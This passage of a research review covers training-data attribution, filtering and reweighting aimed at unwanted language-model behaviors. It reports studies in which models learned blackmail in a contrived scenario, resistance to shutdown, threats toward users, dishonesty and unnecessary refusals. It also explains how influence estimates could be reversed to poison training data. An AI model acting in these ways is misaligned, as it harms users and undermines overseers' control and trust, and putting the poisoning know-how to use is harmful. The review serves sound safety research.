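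Kowal and colleagues also tested filtering on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This result on realistic data is encouraging, but the evil score was low throughout and generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

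### Penalizing and reweighting instead of deleting

Coalson, Bae and colleagues found in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) that deleting influential training data did little to reduce toxic language. They trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text, removed the documents that most influenced toxic output, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Documents with high influence scores often contained many common words and punctuation marks that had nothing to do with toxicity.

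IF-Guide corrects for this by subtracting each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. It then selects at most 2% of the tokens and trains the model to give them a lower probability instead of deleting them.

Coalson and colleagues scored the toxicity of 25 continuations of each prompt from 0 to 1, then averaged the highest scores across prompts. For a model with a billion weights, the average was 0.585 after ordinary training, 0.375 after removing documents that a toxicity classifier had flagged, and 0.118 with IF-Guide. Across four models, IF-Guide reduced toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. It also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising the billion-weight model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2. When the researchers applied IF-Guide to already pretrained models, it reduced toxicity about as well and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%.

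These results show that influence scores can find text worth training against, but not that the model would have been harmless if it had never seen this text. Pushing the billion-parameter model's activations away from its learned direction for toxicity made its output extremely toxic, which suggests the training had partly taught it to suppress toxic language.

Reweighting keeps all the data but changes how much each example counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used it to correct a reward model that favored long, heavily formatted answers. They trained the 9-billion-parameter model on about 75,000 preference pairs. In their benchmark, the longer or more formatted answer is correct on the Easy part and wrong on the Hard part, so a model that judges by appearance does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

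For each training pair, the researchers used the susceptibilities described earlier to estimate how extra weight would change the model's loss on each part of the benchmark. They then chose a target change, a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, and calculated the smallest overall adjustment to the pairs' weights that should produce it. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. The table shows accuracy after retraining, averaged over five seeds.

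| Test | Original data | Targets for 3 difficulty levels | Separate targets for 5 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Requests that deserve an answer, Easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a different benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simpler targets, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, but the reward model became 44 points worse at preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The reweighting had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Setting their weights back to 1 and retraining shrank the drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on Hard. This is strong evidence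 that the reduced weights caused most of the drop, because the researchers predicted the effect of restoring them and then confirmed it.

The overall benefit is less certain because the researchers used the same benchmark to set the targets and measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Their changes to the weights were also much too large for the linear theory to be reliable. They found the right strength by trial and error, and used the susceptibilities only to choose the direction. SteerRM, a competing method that changes a model's activations without retraining, improved Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on another reward model.

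### Why filtering can leave a behavior in place

In their main experiments, Rosser and Lee studied broad habits that OLMo 3 appeared to acquire in fine-tuning, such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 of its fine-tuning examples, removed the top 10% or 25% for each habit, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

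Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples most responsible for refusals made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to a training set of only coding problems brought refusals back. Most of the other habits appeared even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. If so, refusals are unusual because they depend on a fairly small, identifiable part of the fine-tuning data, which makes them easier to control and to damage.

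Filtering also works poorly when the remaining data supports the same behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning data is an obvious place to look for the source of an unwanted trait.

In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda investigated two such traits: doubting that the year is 2026 and attempting blackmail in a contrived scenario. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. Much of the cause was in the answers, since both traits appeared when a more capable Gemini model had written them but mostly disappeared when the model trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other developers'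 models.

They then changed only the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail, while deleting those prompts did almost nothing. After deletion, the model can still generalize from Gemini's other answers, whereas replacement trains it on a different way to respond. An influence score that estimates the effect of removing examples could therefore greatly understate the effect of replacing them.

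Blackmail was especially hard to trace to one source. When most of the training answers came from OLMo, blackmail increased even if Gemini's answers were used only for the 89 prompts that led either model to refuse. This resembles the masking problem in regression, where each group of outliers looks unimportant because others have the same effect. Google DeepMind describes these findings as preliminary. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

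Attribution should work better than reading for detecting data that causes subliminal learning, because a reader can't tell that a list of numbers carries a preference. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) gave models a favorite animal, had them write lists of numbers, and trained other models on the lists. They tested three models with 1 to 7 billion weights and three animals for each, and repeated the training with ten seeds.

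The results were inconsistent. For dogs on Qwen2.5-3B, training on only the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC scored highest passed on the whole preference. The same method worked much less well for elephants. Scoring whole lists generally worked worse than scoring tokens, and on the largest model it had almost no effect except for dogs. The preference seems to depend on a small share of tokens scattered over many lists, so averaging the scores within a list loses much of the information.

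The best method overall compared the lists with what models with other favorite animals would have written, which a developer may be unable to do without knowing how the data was made. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why attribution worked in some cases and failed in others, so a developer would have to retrain each time to check the attribution.

### Forecasting changes before training

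Catching a problem before training would avoid much of this work. *From Data to Behavior* proposes a way to forecast unwanted behavior without changing the model's weights. The method averages the original model's activations over the candidate training examples, adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations on test questions, and counts how often the unwanted behavior appears. The table shows forecasts for Qwen3-14B on four harmless-looking data sets that the researchers built to instill a preference.

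| Intended preference | Rate before training | Forecast | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York City. For pandas in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. The method could still be useful as a warning, since it took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 seconds to fine-tune for the panda preference.

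Even this accuracy is probably optimistic, because the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. Someone who had not yet trained the model could not know which multiple was best. Increasing the multiple did not fix the underestimate for Reagan. In one series of tests, the forecast peaked at about 21%, then fell as the model's output turned into nonsense.

People find such effects hard to predict too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces 6,575 small data sets that each increase one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening a user or acting distressed. Many of them read like ordinary fine-tuning data. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

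In a test with 64 of these data sets, 21 machine learning researchers guessed which behavior each would cause. In 63% of trials, they named a behavior that the data increased. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the data sets increased several behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the data sets increased. When only the intended behavior counted, the model scored 57%, the researchers scored 21% and chance was 12.5%. This makes a language model a better screener than a human expert, though it would still miss many side effects.

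These data sets are harder to forecast than most because the researchers chose ones with surprising effects. The specialized forecaster tested on AlignmentForecastBench did fairly well on less deceptive data. The side effects that Ye and colleagues found were also often modest, and some did not reappear when they repeated the training. But the problem also occurs outside artificial data. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, after it released Claude Opus 4.7, that business-skills data had made the model more dishonest.

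### The cost at full scale

Coalson and colleagues report that scoring a billion tokens takes 145 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, with a billion-weight model, and 7.5 hours with a 160-million-weight model and a faster implementation. The table applies these rates to the amounts of training data given earlier for two open models.

| Data to score | GPU-hours, billion-weight model | GPU-hours, smaller and faster version |
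|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 post-training, 45 billion tokens | 6,500 | 340 |
| Largest K2-Horizon model's main pretraining, 15.1 trillion tokens | 2.2 million | 113,000 |

A large developer can afford to score all its post-training data, but scoring all the pretraining data would be a major expense. Scoring with a model as large as the one in training would cost far more. Testing each proposed change also requires another training run.

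Methods based on activations need much less compute. Kowal and colleagues took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples with the vector filter and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. At those rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and 325 hours with Concept Influence. Computing the susceptibilities for reweighting preference data took even more compute, about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs for 75,000 pairs.

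Small models can sometimes score training data for large ones. For toxicity, the choice of scoring model made little difference. The preference weights that Wang and colleagues calculated on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Together with the differences between models' scores for bad advice, this suggests that using another model's scores is safest when the content is obvious or the models are closely related.

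### Defensive and offensive uses of a sensitivity map

A sensitivity map could help a developer decide where to focus limited effort. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures collected earlier suggest reviewing general instruction data more carefully than math problems, adding a few refusal examples after training on that instruction data, and testing refusals with several seeds. The map should also record the effect of replacing answers, since this can change a behavior even when deleting examples does not. Extra safety data should be tested like any other change, because clean examples can sometimes strengthen a poisoning attack.

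Reviewers should also know where each answer came from. In the Gemini experiments, the model that wrote the answers mattered more than any single topic. If developers record which model wrote each example and what instructions it was given, they can replace one model's answers throughout a data set. They can also compare those answers with other models' answers, which was the most effective approach to subliminal learning.

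The same sensitivity estimates would show an attacker which behaviors take the least data to change. A developer would have to protect all of these behaviors, because an attacker needs only one. Wang and colleagues cite Rosser and others (2026), who showed that influence estimates can be run in reverse to alter training data so that it produces a chosen behavior.

Keeping the model secret would offer limited protection. Of the data sets that Ye and colleagues found using one small model, 72% also increased the intended behavior in all five other models they tried. The share was 53% for the data sets that were hardest to predict. An attacker also usually wouldn't know what else is in the developer's training set, which can determine whether a given amount of poison works.

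The risk of publishing sensitivity estimates depends on how detailed they are. Approximate thresholds for broad kinds of data would help developers plan their tests but would give an attacker little help in deciding what to write. Scores for individual examples are more useful to an attacker, and other developers need them less because the rankings often do not carry over to their own models.
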